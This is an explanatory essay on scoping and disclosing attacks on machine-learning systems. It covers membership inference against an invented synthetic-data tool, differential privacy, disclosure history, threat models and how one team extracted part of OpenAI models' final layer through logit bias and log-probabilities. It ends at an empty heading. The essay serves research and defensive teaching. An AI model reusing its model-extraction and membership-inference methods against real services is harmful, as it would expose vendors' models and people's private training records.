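# Publishing attacks on deployed machine-learning systems: stating the scope of a vulnerability and disclosing it responsibly

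## What an attack paper claims and why its wording matters

An attack paper in machine learning describes a procedure that makes a system violate a security or privacy property its builders meant it to have. Researchers have published such papers about image classifiers, malware detectors, chatbots and statistics drawn from genetic data. They have to decide when and to whom to release the result, and how to word it so that its scope matches the evidence. The wording matters because many of the people who act on the result will read no further than the abstract.

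Take an invented case. SynthWard is a program that learns from a hospital's patient records and then generates artificial ones, which the hospital can share in place of the originals. A research group attacks it. The group could announce the result with a headline:

> Synthetic data does not protect patients: we identify the people behind the records.

Or it could give an exact statement:

> We attacked SynthWard 2.1 after training it on 1,000 people's records with its differential-privacy option off. An attacker who already holds a person's full record can test whether that person was among the 1,000. The test flagged 9% of members and 1% of non-members. With 50,000 training records, it did no better than guessing.

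A hospital privacy officer who sees only the headline may drop the program and perhaps go back to sending out real records with the names removed, which is probably worse. An officer who has the exact statement can check how many records the hospital trained on and whether the option was on. SynthWard's maker can do nothing about "synthetic data", but it can raise the minimum number of records in version 2.1 or switch the option on by default. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of twelve systems for reporting AI faults, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) heard from developers that a repair requires the model, the version, the access channel and the location, but most of the reporting forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text. A regulator who reads only the headline might issue guidance against a whole family of methods. Other researchers could use the exact statement to rerun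 the experiment with 5,000 records and find out where the leak stops, which they couldn't do from the headline alone.

### Kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and six kinds matter most here. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, for instance by mistaking a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes examples in the training data. Model extraction recovers a model's parameters or facts about its structure. Training-data extraction makes a generative model output material it was trained on. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data. Reconstruction recovers the content of private records from something computed from them, such as published totals or a trained model.

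Some attacks are cheap. In his essay *Why I attack*, Nicholas Carlini (2024), a researcher known for breaking other people's defences, describes how to poison image models for under a hundred dollars. The attacker buys expired web domains that training sets still link to and puts new pictures there.

The attack on SynthWard is membership inference, but the headline ("we identify the people behind the records") would lead most readers to imagine reconstruction. The attacker in the experiment already had the full record and learned only whether it was in the training data. That fact can still do harm. As NIST notes, knowing that somebody took part in a study of patients with a rare disease has privacy implications, because it nearly reveals the diagnosis.

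### Algorithm, trained model, deployed system

An algorithm is a procedure, such as a way of training a model or of scrambling images before sharing them. A trained model is the result of running a training algorithm once on a particular set of data. A deployed system is a model together with its interface, filters, query limits, and rules for users. Evidence about one of these does not apply to another without further argument.

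If the designers of a scrambling algorithm promise that it hides every image, one recovered image refutes the promise for everybody who relies on it, but it doesn't show that an attacker can recover every image, or even most. Zhang (2026) explains in a position paper, *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, that a defence claim is implicitly universal, while an attack claim need only be existential. An attack paper succeeds if its procedure works for at least one combination of model, setting and attacker. The SynthWard headline states a finding of this kind as though it held for all synthetic data.

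With a single trained model, the outcome may depend on accidents of its training, as it depended on the number of records in the invented case. It may even depend on the user. In *Securing AI*, written for the Georgetown think tank CSET, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) wrote that many systems adapt to each user, so one user's copy of a base model can have a weakness that another user's copy lacks.

The weakness in a deployed system may lie outside the model. In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) treat infrastructure reports as a separate category. These concern the components around a model, such as the software library PyTorch, and not the model's performance. The rest of the system can also help the defender. For example, a product's query limit may stop an attack that works on the model alone.

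A claim can be both exact and strong. In the abstract of a 2024 paper on OpenAI's language models, Carlini and his co-authors state that for under $20 they extracted the entire projection matrix of the models Ada and Babbage, using ordinary customer access to the programming interface. The projection matrix is the table of numbers that converts a model's internal state into scores for the next word, and the abstract specifies that they recovered it up to symmetries. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they report recovering only the size of the internal state and estimate that recovering the whole matrix would cost under $2,000. Carlini later summed up the work in his essay as stealing part of ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars, which does not tell a reader whether the part was a matrix or a single number.

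### What differential privacy guarantees

The invented attackers left SynthWard's differential-privacy option off, and this limits the reach of their result more than anything else in the exact statement. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about an algorithm: it limits how much one person's data can change what comes out. Designers achieve it by adding random noise to the computation. Let M be the algorithm, let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains a certain person's record and the other lacks it, and let S be any set of possible outputs. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair (taken in either order) and every S,

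Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0, every output is equally likely with or without the person. At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72, so one person's presence can make an output at most about 2.72 times as likely.

This inequality limits membership inference. Let S be the set of outputs that lead an attacker to answer "yes, this patient was in the data". The rate at which the attacker flags members is then at most e^ε times the rate for outsiders. At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of outsiders can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of members. The attack on SynthWard flagged 9% of members. Allowing for sampling error, no attack can do that against a correctly built method with ε = 1, because a ratio of nine to one requires an ε of at least 2.2. The headline about synthetic data therefore covers methods that provably cannot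 leak as much as the attack reported.

The guarantee has limits, and its defenders can overstate it too. At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, and the ceiling in the example rises above 100%, so it rules nothing out. A hospital therefore learns very little from the phrase "differentially private" without a value of ε. Many practical methods also satisfy only a looser version, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The inequality describes the algorithm on paper, so a programming error can break the guarantee in the product.

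Attack results have moved institutions towards differential privacy. According to NIST, the US Census Bureau ran a large study of how far an attacker could reconstruct individual data from census releases, and the study motivated the bureau to use differential privacy for the 2020 census.

### Vulnerabilities, flaws and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit to violate a system's security or privacy. "Flaw" is a broader term, which Longpre and colleagues apply to any conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, with or without malice. For example, a hiring model that marks down one group of applicants has a flaw even if nobody is attacking it.

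An ordinary mistake by a machine-learning system is not necessarily a vulnerability. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some messages. A report of one missed message is of little use to the vendor (the company or group that runs or maintains the system), and even thousands of such reports may not change much. A report is valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter.

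The vulnerability is a defect in the system, not the published procedure, as Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. Somebody else may find that defect even if the first finder keeps quiet.

Carlini calls a vulnerability patchable if the people who built the system can fix it and so prevent its exploitation. His standard example is a hole in a web server, which does no more harm once the developers install a correction. At the other extreme he puts a hypothetical break of AES, a cipher used all over the internet. The owners of encrypted files could switch to a better cipher, but anyone who had already downloaded the files could decrypt them. How patchable a vulnerability is strongly affects how long to withhold the result. Many vulnerabilities in machine learning fall between these extremes. CSET found that patches for machine-learning systems often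 close the hole only in part, and at significant expense or loss of performance.

### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and non-disclosure

Machine-learning researchers took their terms for publishing vulnerabilities from software security. Under non-disclosure, everyone who knows of a vulnerability keeps it private, sometimes under contract. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, typically including working attack code, and may give the vendor no warning. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and waits to publish so that there is time for a fix. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, also describes limited disclosure in its guide *Disclosure Choices*. In this form, the finder tells the public enough for users to protect themselves but withholds the attack code.

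Goerzen and Coleman, in *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), trace full disclosure to the hackers of the 1990s, who published vulnerabilities openly partly to be recognised as trustworthy professionals. Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin founded in 1993, carried vulnerabilities whether or not the vendor had responded. The security writer Bruce Schneier called full disclosure "a damned good idea" in a 2007 essay. He wrote that researchers turned to it because vendors ignored private reports and dismissed vulnerabilities announced without details as "theoretical", but began to make repairs once the details were published in full.

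Vendors disagreed. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, written after worms such as Code Red and Nimda had spread through computer networks that year, Microsoft's Scott Culp (2001) accused the security community of giving the worms' creators their blueprints. The compromise, a private warning followed by publication, was called responsible disclosure until Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) changed "responsible" to "coordinated". CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* treats the two names as synonyms but prefers the newer one, because "responsible" draws attention to who is good or bad and away from the problem.

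Schneier accepted the compromise but cautioned that it works only while full disclosure remains a threat. The case for silence is harder to test. CERT/CC observes that data on the results of non-disclosure are hard to get because the vulnerabilities stay hidden.

### Overstatement and understatement

The group that attacked SynthWard could also have understated its finding by writing that it "observed modest leakage in some configurations". A small clinic with 800 records and the privacy option off would not realise that this description applied to it, and would go on publishing.

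Cattell and colleagues describe both errors in the case of content moderation on social networks. An outsider may file a report that looks damning but reveals no real fault, and the public loses trust in a system that works. Or the vendor may reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot verify, and the fault remains. One can add that overstatement also leads users to abandon a sound method and researchers to spend their time defending against an attack that would seldom work in practice.

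Zhang thinks the field tends to overstate attacks, because researchers routinely evaluate them under favourable conditions and hold defences to a stricter standard. Among the works cited by 16 survey papers, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers; in security venues alone, the figures were 189 and 90. These counts are weak evidence, because they depend on the choice of surveys, several of which cover only one class of attack, and because a surplus of attack papers does not show that any of them claims too much. The surveys themselves contain better evidence, since specialists complain in them of hand-picked threat models and of strong claims that rest on weak controls. Lohn and Hoffman likewise judged in 2022 that attacks on machine learning were brittle, often failed, and had caused less disruption in the real world than in the laboratory. But they wrote before chatbots were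 widely used, and the twenty-dollar extraction from OpenAI's models worked on a commercial service.

Understating an attack does harm because people keep using the vulnerable system. When Carlini breaks a scheme for encrypting private datasets, he publishes as soon as he can, because each day he waits, somebody might trust the scheme and expose their data. Hall and colleagues warn that relying on secrecy creates a false sense of security, and a vague abstract can give users much the same feeling.

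One reason to fear understating an attack on a privacy method more than exaggerating it is that a hospital that releases records under a broken method cannot recall the copies. A hospital that gives up a sound method because of an exaggerated claim can return to it after a correction. But exaggeration can also lead to an irreversible release, as when the privacy officer abandons SynthWard because of a headline and sends out real records without the names.

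## Stating the target, the attacker and the conditions

The exact statement about SynthWard was useful to the hospital because it specified a version, a setting, a number of records and an attacker who already held the patient's file. Such sentences make up a scope statement, the part of a paper that states which systems, attackers and conditions the result does and does not cover. Security researchers call the assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources a threat model.

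A complete scope statement has nine parts. Leaving one out usually makes the attack look stronger than it was, because readers tend to assume that it works on the product they use and that the attacker they fear could carry it out.

### The parts of a scope statement

A paper needs to state the target's version as well as its name. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) spent about $200 to measure the internal state of one version of gpt-3.5-turbo and about $800 on another. A reader who saw only "gpt-3.5-turbo" and the lower figure would underestimate the cost of attacking the second version by a factor of four. Researchers who attacked a model they had trained to resemble a product also have to say so, or readers will think the attack worked on the product itself.

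The date matters because vendors change their systems. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) report querying version 0125 of gpt-3.5-turbo from 1 to 19 February 2024. OpenAI changed its programming interface (API) on 3 March. Without the date, a reader in April would have assumed that the attack still cost the same as in February.

An attacker may have access to the model's weights (its parameters), the scores it gives to possible answers, or only the final text or label. Authors often call an attacker who sees inside the model "white-box" and one who sees only inputs and outputs "black-box". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found that these labels have no settled meaning. In one paper the white-box attacker has the training data, in another they don't, and a third paper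 uses "grey-box" for an attacker who sees inside the model but lacks the data. One group wrote in a single sentence that its attacker had no access to the target model and had API access to it. Readers can therefore think that an attack requiring the training data is open to people who could never get that data. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the box terms and specifying, for each component of the system, what the attacker knows about it and whether they can read or change it.

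Scores need separate mention because they can reveal more than the answer does. *What do your logits know?* (2026) used only a model's top twenty scores, of the kind a standard interface exposes, to predict attributes of the input that nobody had asked the model about. The predictions were better than chance.

It is easy to overstate what an attacker knows. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines a published attack on software that looks for hospital staff snooping in patients' records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who makes extra record requests so that the software does not flag the one that matters. The attack's designers assumed that this person had the detection model's parameters and knew either the whole week's access log, about 82,000 requests, or 30% of it. Eykholt and colleagues reckoned that a doctor sees about 140 patients in a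 seven-day week and, to know even 30% of the log, would have to infer some 24,600 further requests correctly. Their estimate is rough, since one patient can generate several requests and staff also notice what colleagues do, but the doctor would know enough only if it were too low by a factor of more than 170. If the abstract omits these assumptions, readers will think that any nurse could carry out the attack.

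"An attacker who poisons the training data" could mean someone who changes a thousandth of the data or someone who changes a third of it, and the second attacker is far stronger and much rarer. Attackers also differ in whether they only watch or also interfere. In federated learning, where participants keep their data and send a server only model updates, an honest server that reads the updates is a weaker attacker than a malicious one that also alters the model it sends out.

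Readers can use the number of queries and the cost to judge who could carry out an attack, but a query count alone can mislead. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven machine-learning detectors. Four teams succeeded on every page, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners used the fewest queries, but they were a team of two and finished on the last day of the 42-day contest. The team with 608 queries was one person who finished on day 12, and the team with 9,982 had probably automated most of the work. The winners had waited to see how their rivals did, so 42 days overstates their labour, but ranking the attacks by queries still leaves out most of the effort they took. Papers that omit the hours and expertise involved make an attack look as though anybody could repeat it.

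Researchers also need to list the safeguards that were switched on. In a case study by Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam defence has four layers. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second checks whether an account obtained its permissions legitimately, the third looks for abnormal activity, and only the last examines the content. Academic attacks usually target a content classifier like the one in the last layer, but a real spammer must get past all four layers and typically can't tell which one blocked a post.

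Eykholt and colleagues measured how much one safeguard affects an attack's success. They attacked a small image classifier with a method that needs only the model's scores, and it succeeded in all 100 trials after an average of 63 queries. They then added a detector that checked whether each query was a near-duplicate of any of the previous fifty, and it caught the attacker in 76 of 100 trials. An attacker who put enough harmless queries between the hostile ones could evade the detector nearly every time, but only by making many more queries. The 100% success rate therefore applies only to the classifier without its detector.

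The paper must also define success, because the choice of measure can change how effective an attack appears. With 30% of the log, the hospital attack got the snooper's real request past the software 70% of the time, but only 25% of the cover requests escaped detection. A snooper whose cover requests set off alarms is still poorly hidden, so the 70% figure alone would overstate the attack's success.

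Finally, readers need to know what was not tested. Eykholt and colleagues point out that no results were reported for the hospital attack with an insider whose knowledge of the log was partly wrong. If a paper covers two models from one vendor and does not mention any others, many readers will assume the finding applies to the whole market.

### How often real systems grant the access that researchers assume

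Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on machine-learning attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems, 89% were limited to neural networks, and 27% did not cover costs at all. These figures predate the spread of chatbots and exclude machine-learning conferences. Apruzzese and colleagues object to the overall pattern, which leaves most deployed systems unstudied, and do not accuse any single paper of error.

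To see what attackers do in practice, the researchers examined pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022. There were 9,174 of these that imitated frequently targeted websites, and the researchers inspected about 4,600 to find 100 that somebody might have altered to evade the detector. The tricks were simple: blurred or cropped logos, odd versions of the company's name, or no name at all. None looked like the result of a gradient-based attack, in which the attacker calculates how each small change to the input would shift the model's output, although the researchers acknowledged that they could not prove this. The sample also leaves out any page that fooled the detector completely, since the detector would not have marked it as uncertain.

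Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) compares the answers with the assumptions in published attacks.

| Attack | Common assumption in research | Practitioners' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion using the model's parameters | Outsiders have the parameters and can submit inputs | 4.1% grant both |
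| Evasion by queries alone | 100 to 1,000 queries (8 of 11 papers) | 34.6% meet the basic conditions; 4.8% set a limit in this range |
| Model stealing | 100 to 100,000 queries (25 of 40 papers) | 35.3% accept queries and return outputs; 12.2% set a limit in this range |
| Data poisoning | Attacker alters 10–30% of the training data (13 of 16 papers) | 6.6% give outsiders access to the training data |

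Practitioners tended to allow either fewer than 100 queries or an unlimited number, with about 16% of the sample in each group. An attack that needs 500 queries fails against the first group and uses fewer than it could against the second. The figure for poisoning understates the danger, because many companies that restrict access to their training data take some of it from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it before they collect it.

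Grosse and colleagues concluded that research often assumes too much in the attacker's favor. They also found that the assumptions behind all six attacks they studied hold in some real systems. In 4.1% of the sample, or about eleven systems, the operators give outsiders everything a white-box evasion requires.

The survey can't establish how exposed the public is. Most respondents were in Europe or North America, a quarter skipped at least one of the main questions about access, and the answers cover only the routes that practitioners knew about. Grosse and colleagues also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The survey counts systems, so a small firm's in-house model has the same weight as a chatbot with millions of users.

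### Realistic and worst-case attackers

Several researchers conclude from evidence like this that an attack should count only if it works against the whole system. Eykholt and colleagues agree with Zhang that the field holds defences to a stricter standard than attacks. They argue that an attack that begins with stolen parameters presupposes a larger security failure, which the defender may be able to remedy by ordinary means such as monitoring, query limits and better passwords. Reviewers who ignore those remedies in effect require the model to withstand every attack on its own.

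Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, go further and argue that most real applications may not immediately need models hardened against attack. To support this, they suppose that an ordinary model is right with probability A, that a share p of its inputs come from attackers, and that every attack on it succeeds. A hardened model is as accurate on hostile inputs as on others, but its accuracy is only A − z. If all errors are equally serious, hardening is worthwhile only when z is smaller than A × p. For example, if an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are hostile, the hardened version must be more than 94.05% accurate.

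The conclusion depends heavily on a successful attack costing the same as an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank, which can pursue an ordinary borrower who defaults but may never recover money that a fraudster has moved abroad. If a successful attack costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary error, then by the same equation a hardened model is the better choice even if it is right only half the time.

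Researchers also have good reasons to assume a powerful attacker. Athalye and colleagues wrote that it is "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially", a view that Eykholt and colleagues quote and dispute. A defence that withstands an attacker who knows everything will also withstand weaker ones, but a defence tested only against a weak attacker may still fail against a stronger one. Cryptographers have long followed a similar rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires a system to stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public.

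Secrecy also fails in practice. Eykholt and colleagues recount how Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, left source code and security credentials exposed on a misconfigured server, which would have let an intruder download information about its models. The email-security company Proofpoint put its spam model's outputs in the headers of the messages it scanned. Researchers collected enough of these outputs to train a copy of the model, then used the copy to design messages that got past the original. Neither company meant to grant this access, and their staff would probably not have reported it in a survey.

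Much of this dispute goes away once a paper specifies which question it answers. The strongest attacker is the right one for testing whether a defence works as claimed, and Apruzzese and colleagues accept this for research. To tell a hospital how much risk its product faces, researchers need to test it with only the access outsiders have and with the hospital's safeguards running. A paper that starts from leaked parameters can make a claim about the model, but it shouldn't make one about the product unless it also shows how an attacker would obtain the parameters.

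### A worked example: part of a production language model

The extraction from OpenAI's models shows what a full scope statement looks like for a deployed system. A language model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word) by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It computes these scores in its last step:

z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the model's internal state (a list of h numbers), W is the projection matrix, and z is the list of logits, one for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. h is much smaller than l. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have an h between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns of W. If an attacker collects the logits for more than h random prompts, each further list is a weighted sum of the lists already collected, and the point at which this starts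 reveals h. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, where h is 2,048, the attack gave 2,047.

Applying a standard operation, singular value decomposition, to the same lists then yields W · G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. No number of queries can determine W itself, because one could change W and compensate in the earlier layers without changing any output. This is what the abstract means by recovery "up to symmetries".

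OpenAI's interface did not hand out full lists of logits. It returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose, which is useful for steering the output. The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens at once, which lifts them into the top five beside R, the token that would have come first anyway. For each lifted token i, with y standing for the log-probabilities that the interface returns,

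z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

The subtraction cancels everything that depends on the rest of the vocabulary. The attacker works through the vocabulary four tokens at a time and recovers the whole list, up to a constant that does not matter.

From the results that Carlini and colleagues report, the scope statement comes out as follows.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Five OpenAI models: two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo ("instruct" and 1106), babbage-002, and the older babbage and ada |
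| Date | Models on offer on 1 January 2024, before OpenAI changed the interface in March |
| Access | Ordinary customer queries with top-five log-probabilities and logit bias; no weights |
| Attacker's knowledge | Nothing about the parameters; the attack relies on h being smaller than l |
| Ability to alter | Can bias logits in the attacker's own queries; cannot change the model or its training data |
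| Queries and cost | Size h: from $1 (ada) to $800 (gpt-3.5-turbo-1106). Matrix: under 20 million queries and $4 for ada, under 40 million and $12 for babbage |
| Safeguards | The live interface; OpenAI had approved the tests, so they do not show whether it would have stopped a hostile customer |
| Success | Size: exact match, which OpenAI confirmed. Matrix: typical error of 0.0007 or less per entry, after alignment with the true matrix |
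| Not tested | Matrix extraction on the other three models; GPT-4; Google's PaLM-2; any layer except the last |

Two of these entries differ from what a hurried reader would take from the paper. The abstract's estimate of under $2,000 to extract the matrix of gpt-3.5-turbo fits the "instruct" version, while the estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 is $8,000. The text also states that the size and matrix attacks both worked on all five models, but the results table marks matrix extraction as "not implemented" for three of them. The narrower reading is safer because the table is more specific and explains that the team left out these extractions to protect the weights.

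Three headlines would have been easy to write about this work, and all of them are false.

> Researchers steal ChatGPT.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that recovered one layer of two older models and only the hidden dimension, h, of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. In a blog post with the same title, the team wrote "Probably not" about whether the attack could extend to an entire model. The method requires the last step to be a plain matrix multiplication, and it fails on operations in the earlier layers.

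> Researchers extract the exact final layer of GPT-3.5 for $2,000.

Nobody carried out that extraction. The $2,000 is an estimate, and even a successful attack would have returned W · G and not W.

> Every AI model behind a commercial interface is open to this theft.

The attack required logit bias, so vendors that did not offer it, including Anthropic, were not vulnerable. Google did offer it, and the post's opening line lists PaLM-2 among the models the attack could partly steal. But all the published measurements on commercial models are from OpenAI, the only vendor whose models the team had advance permission to attack.

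The team thought of the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when it realised that commercial interfaces exposed enough for the attack to work. This is a reason to study attacks before any product is vulnerable to them. The team built a proof of concept in November. In December it notified every vulnerable service it knew of, and several popular services that were not vulnerable but might be to a variant. It got OpenAI's approval before extracting any parameters and deleted the data afterwards. Google changed its interface after the standard 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The team then published. Carlini says he reported the flaw first because it could be patched, and published afterwards because the attack follows from simple linear algebra and someone else was bound to find it.

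Both vendors restricted queries that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. The attack is still possible, but its cost rises about tenfold by Carlini and colleagues' estimate. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that mapping the possible outputs of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo costs about $500 with log-probabilities and $16,000 without. Removing logit bias altogether would stop every known version of the attack, but customers use the feature to block unwanted words and control the output. Researchers have since found other leaks in commercial interfaces. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), for example, recovered hidden reasoning text from several models.

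Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness and published a week after Carlini's team. At OpenAI's request, Carlini's team withheld the sizes of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of about 4,096 for version 0125, although their measurement had indicated a number between 4,600 and 4,650. They chose 4,096 because designers usually pick powers of two and because corrupted outputs would raise the measured figure. That reasoning is plausible, but the abstract gives the estimate without it, so a reader can't tell that the measurement supports only an upper limit of about 4,650.

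The two teams also disagreed about whether the leak was a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues treated it as one that vendors should fix. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call it a feature, because customers can use it to detect unannounced changes to a model, and they saw no need for vendors to alter their interfaces.

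## Choosing a measure that supports the claim

The same membership-inference attack on the same data can look harmless by one measure and severe by another. Researchers therefore need a measure that fits the question they raise in their abstract.

### Error rates and base rates

Suppose that another group attacks SynthWard with a test that flags 5% of the people in the training data (the members) and 0.1% of everyone else. The 5% is the true-positive rate, the share of members that the test flags. The 0.1% is the false-positive rate, the share of non-members that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of members flagged and the share of non-members left alone:

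(5% + 99.9%) / 2 ≈ 52%.

A coin toss scores 50%, so a reader who sees only this figure will conclude that the attack barely works.

Precision, the share of accusations that are correct, gives the opposite impression. If the group tries its test on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it makes 50 correct accusations and 1 false one, a precision of 98%.

The share of members in a pool is called the base rate, and real attackers seldom have a pool where it is 50%. If an insurer held files on 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data, the base rate would be 1%. The test would still find 50 members, but it would also flag 99 of the 99,000 others, so only about a third of the people it flagged would be members. Even so, a flagged person would be over thirty times as likely to be a member as someone picked at random from the pool.

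The general rule is that the odds that a flagged person is a member equal

(odds before the test) × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

Here the ratio is 50, so odds of 1 to 99 become 50 to 99. Differential privacy limits this ratio to e^ε.

Balanced accuracy doesn't show the ratio of correct to false accusations. A test that flags 52.5% of members and 47.6% of non-members also scores about 52%, but on the insurer's files it would produce 525 correct accusations and more than 47,000 false ones. Ordinary accuracy is no better when members are rare. The test that finds 5% of members classifies 98.95% of the insurer's files correctly, while a test that flags nobody scores 99%.

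| Figure | Sentence it supports | Sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy of 52% | Averaged over members and non-members, the test is slightly better than a coin toss. | The program protects its patients. |
| 5% true positives at 0.1% false positives | The test finds one member in twenty and wrongly flags one outsider in a thousand. | The test is right 99.9% of the time when it accuses someone. |
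| Precision of 98%, half the pool members | If half the people tested are members, nearly all accusations are right. | Anyone the test flags is almost certainly in the data. |
| Precision of 34%, 1% of the pool members | If one person in a hundred is a member, a third of the accusations are right. | The attack is usually wrong and can be ignored. |

The precision figures also depend on how well the group has measured the false-positive rate. One false positive among 1,000 non-members is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%. For the insurer's files, precision could be anywhere from 8% to 95%. The group would have to test many more non-members to say anything useful about large populations.

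Work on language models often reports the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) describes an attack on the model Llama 3.1 8B with an AUC of 0.74 and a true-positive rate of 12.4% at 1% false positives. The attack therefore scores a member above a non-member about three times in four. At that false-positive rate, it finds about one member in eight, and if 1% of the candidates were members, only about one accusation in nine would be right. Readers can't work out those rates from the AUC, so a paper needs to report the true-positive and false-positive rates as well. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues that accuracy and AUC can reflect quirks of the dataset or the model's architecture instead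 of memorisation.

### Average and worst-case exposure

All of these figures are averages over many people. Suppose that SynthWard is trained on 10,000 patients, ten of whom have diseases so rare that an attack always flags them when they are in the data and never when they are not. For everyone else the attack is guesswork, flagging 0.1% of members and 0.1% of non-members. It will flag the ten patients and about ten other members, for a true-positive rate of 0.2% and a balanced accuracy of 50.05%. A paper could truthfully report that the attack was barely better than chance on average, although the ten patients have no protection. If the hospital added 90,000 ordinary patients, the true-positive rate would fall to 0.11%, but the ten would be just as exposed. An average similarity score for reconstructed images can hide a few perfect recoveries in the same way.

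*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives an extreme example of this, a mock defence called "name and shame". It reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. Under the usual evaluation, this defence appears safer as the dataset grows.

Ordinary models show a milder version of the problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 4% of members on average across the whole collection, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed photograph.

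Aerni and colleagues found three faults in how researchers test privacy defences that come without a mathematical guarantee. The tests average results over the whole dataset. They use attacks that are weak or not adapted to the defence. They also compare the defence with versions of differentially private training that are much less accurate than they need to be. In the five cases examined, none of these baselines exceeded 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

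To correct the first fault without training thousands of models for every defence, they planted 500 "canaries", records designed to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones. For most defences, these were photographs with wrong labels. They trained 64 models per defence, with each canary in the training data of half of them, and counted how many members the attacks found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

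| Method | How it is supposed to protect records | Found, ordinary records | Found, canaries | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Makes the model less confident and scrambles its confidence scores | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.3% |
| RelaxLoss | Stops the model from fitting its training data too closely | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.9% |
| SELENA | Teaches the final model about each record through models that never saw it | 6.8% | 52.7% | 93.1% |
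| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR version) | Learns most of what it knows without labels | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.2% |
| DFKD | Trains the final model only on synthetic images | 1.3% | 72.2% | 92.4% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for accuracy | Limits each record's influence on training and adds noise | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| No defence | | 13.4% | 100% | 94.5% |

DFKD is the clearest case. Aerni and colleagues used the same attack for both of its figures, so the rise from 1.3% to 72.2% comes entirely from the choice of records. DFKD looked like the most private of the five defences on average but was among the least private for canaries. Some earlier researchers had argued that such methods were private because the synthetic images did not look like the originals.

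The canary figures support the claim that DFKD leaves unusual records in CIFAR-10 nearly unprotected, which is enough to refute a claim that it protects everybody. They do not mean that an attacker can identify 72% of the people in a training set, because few real records are as exposed as a canary. When Aerni and colleagues took the 500 most vulnerable photographs in the undefended models, the top 1% of the collection, the attack found 63% of them. The experiments also cover only one set of images.

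DP-SGD, the standard method of differentially private training, did better than the other defenses even though Aerni and colleagues set its noise so low that ε exceeded 100 million. The privacy guarantee is worthless at that value, so a vendor who used these settings could cite the measured 9.5% but could not call the model provably private. But when the team raised DP-SGD's accuracy to 91.8%, the attack found 63.2% of canaries. SELENA was more accurate than that, and the attack found fewer canaries against it.

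Damien Desfontaines, a privacy specialist, calculated in *Paper highlight* that the new tests made attacks between 7 and 53 times as successful. He blames incentives, because a researcher who builds a stronger attack on their own defence does extra work that can only make the defence harder to publish. He offers this as an opinion, without hard data, but it fits the pattern that Aerni and colleagues found.

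### Membership tests on language models

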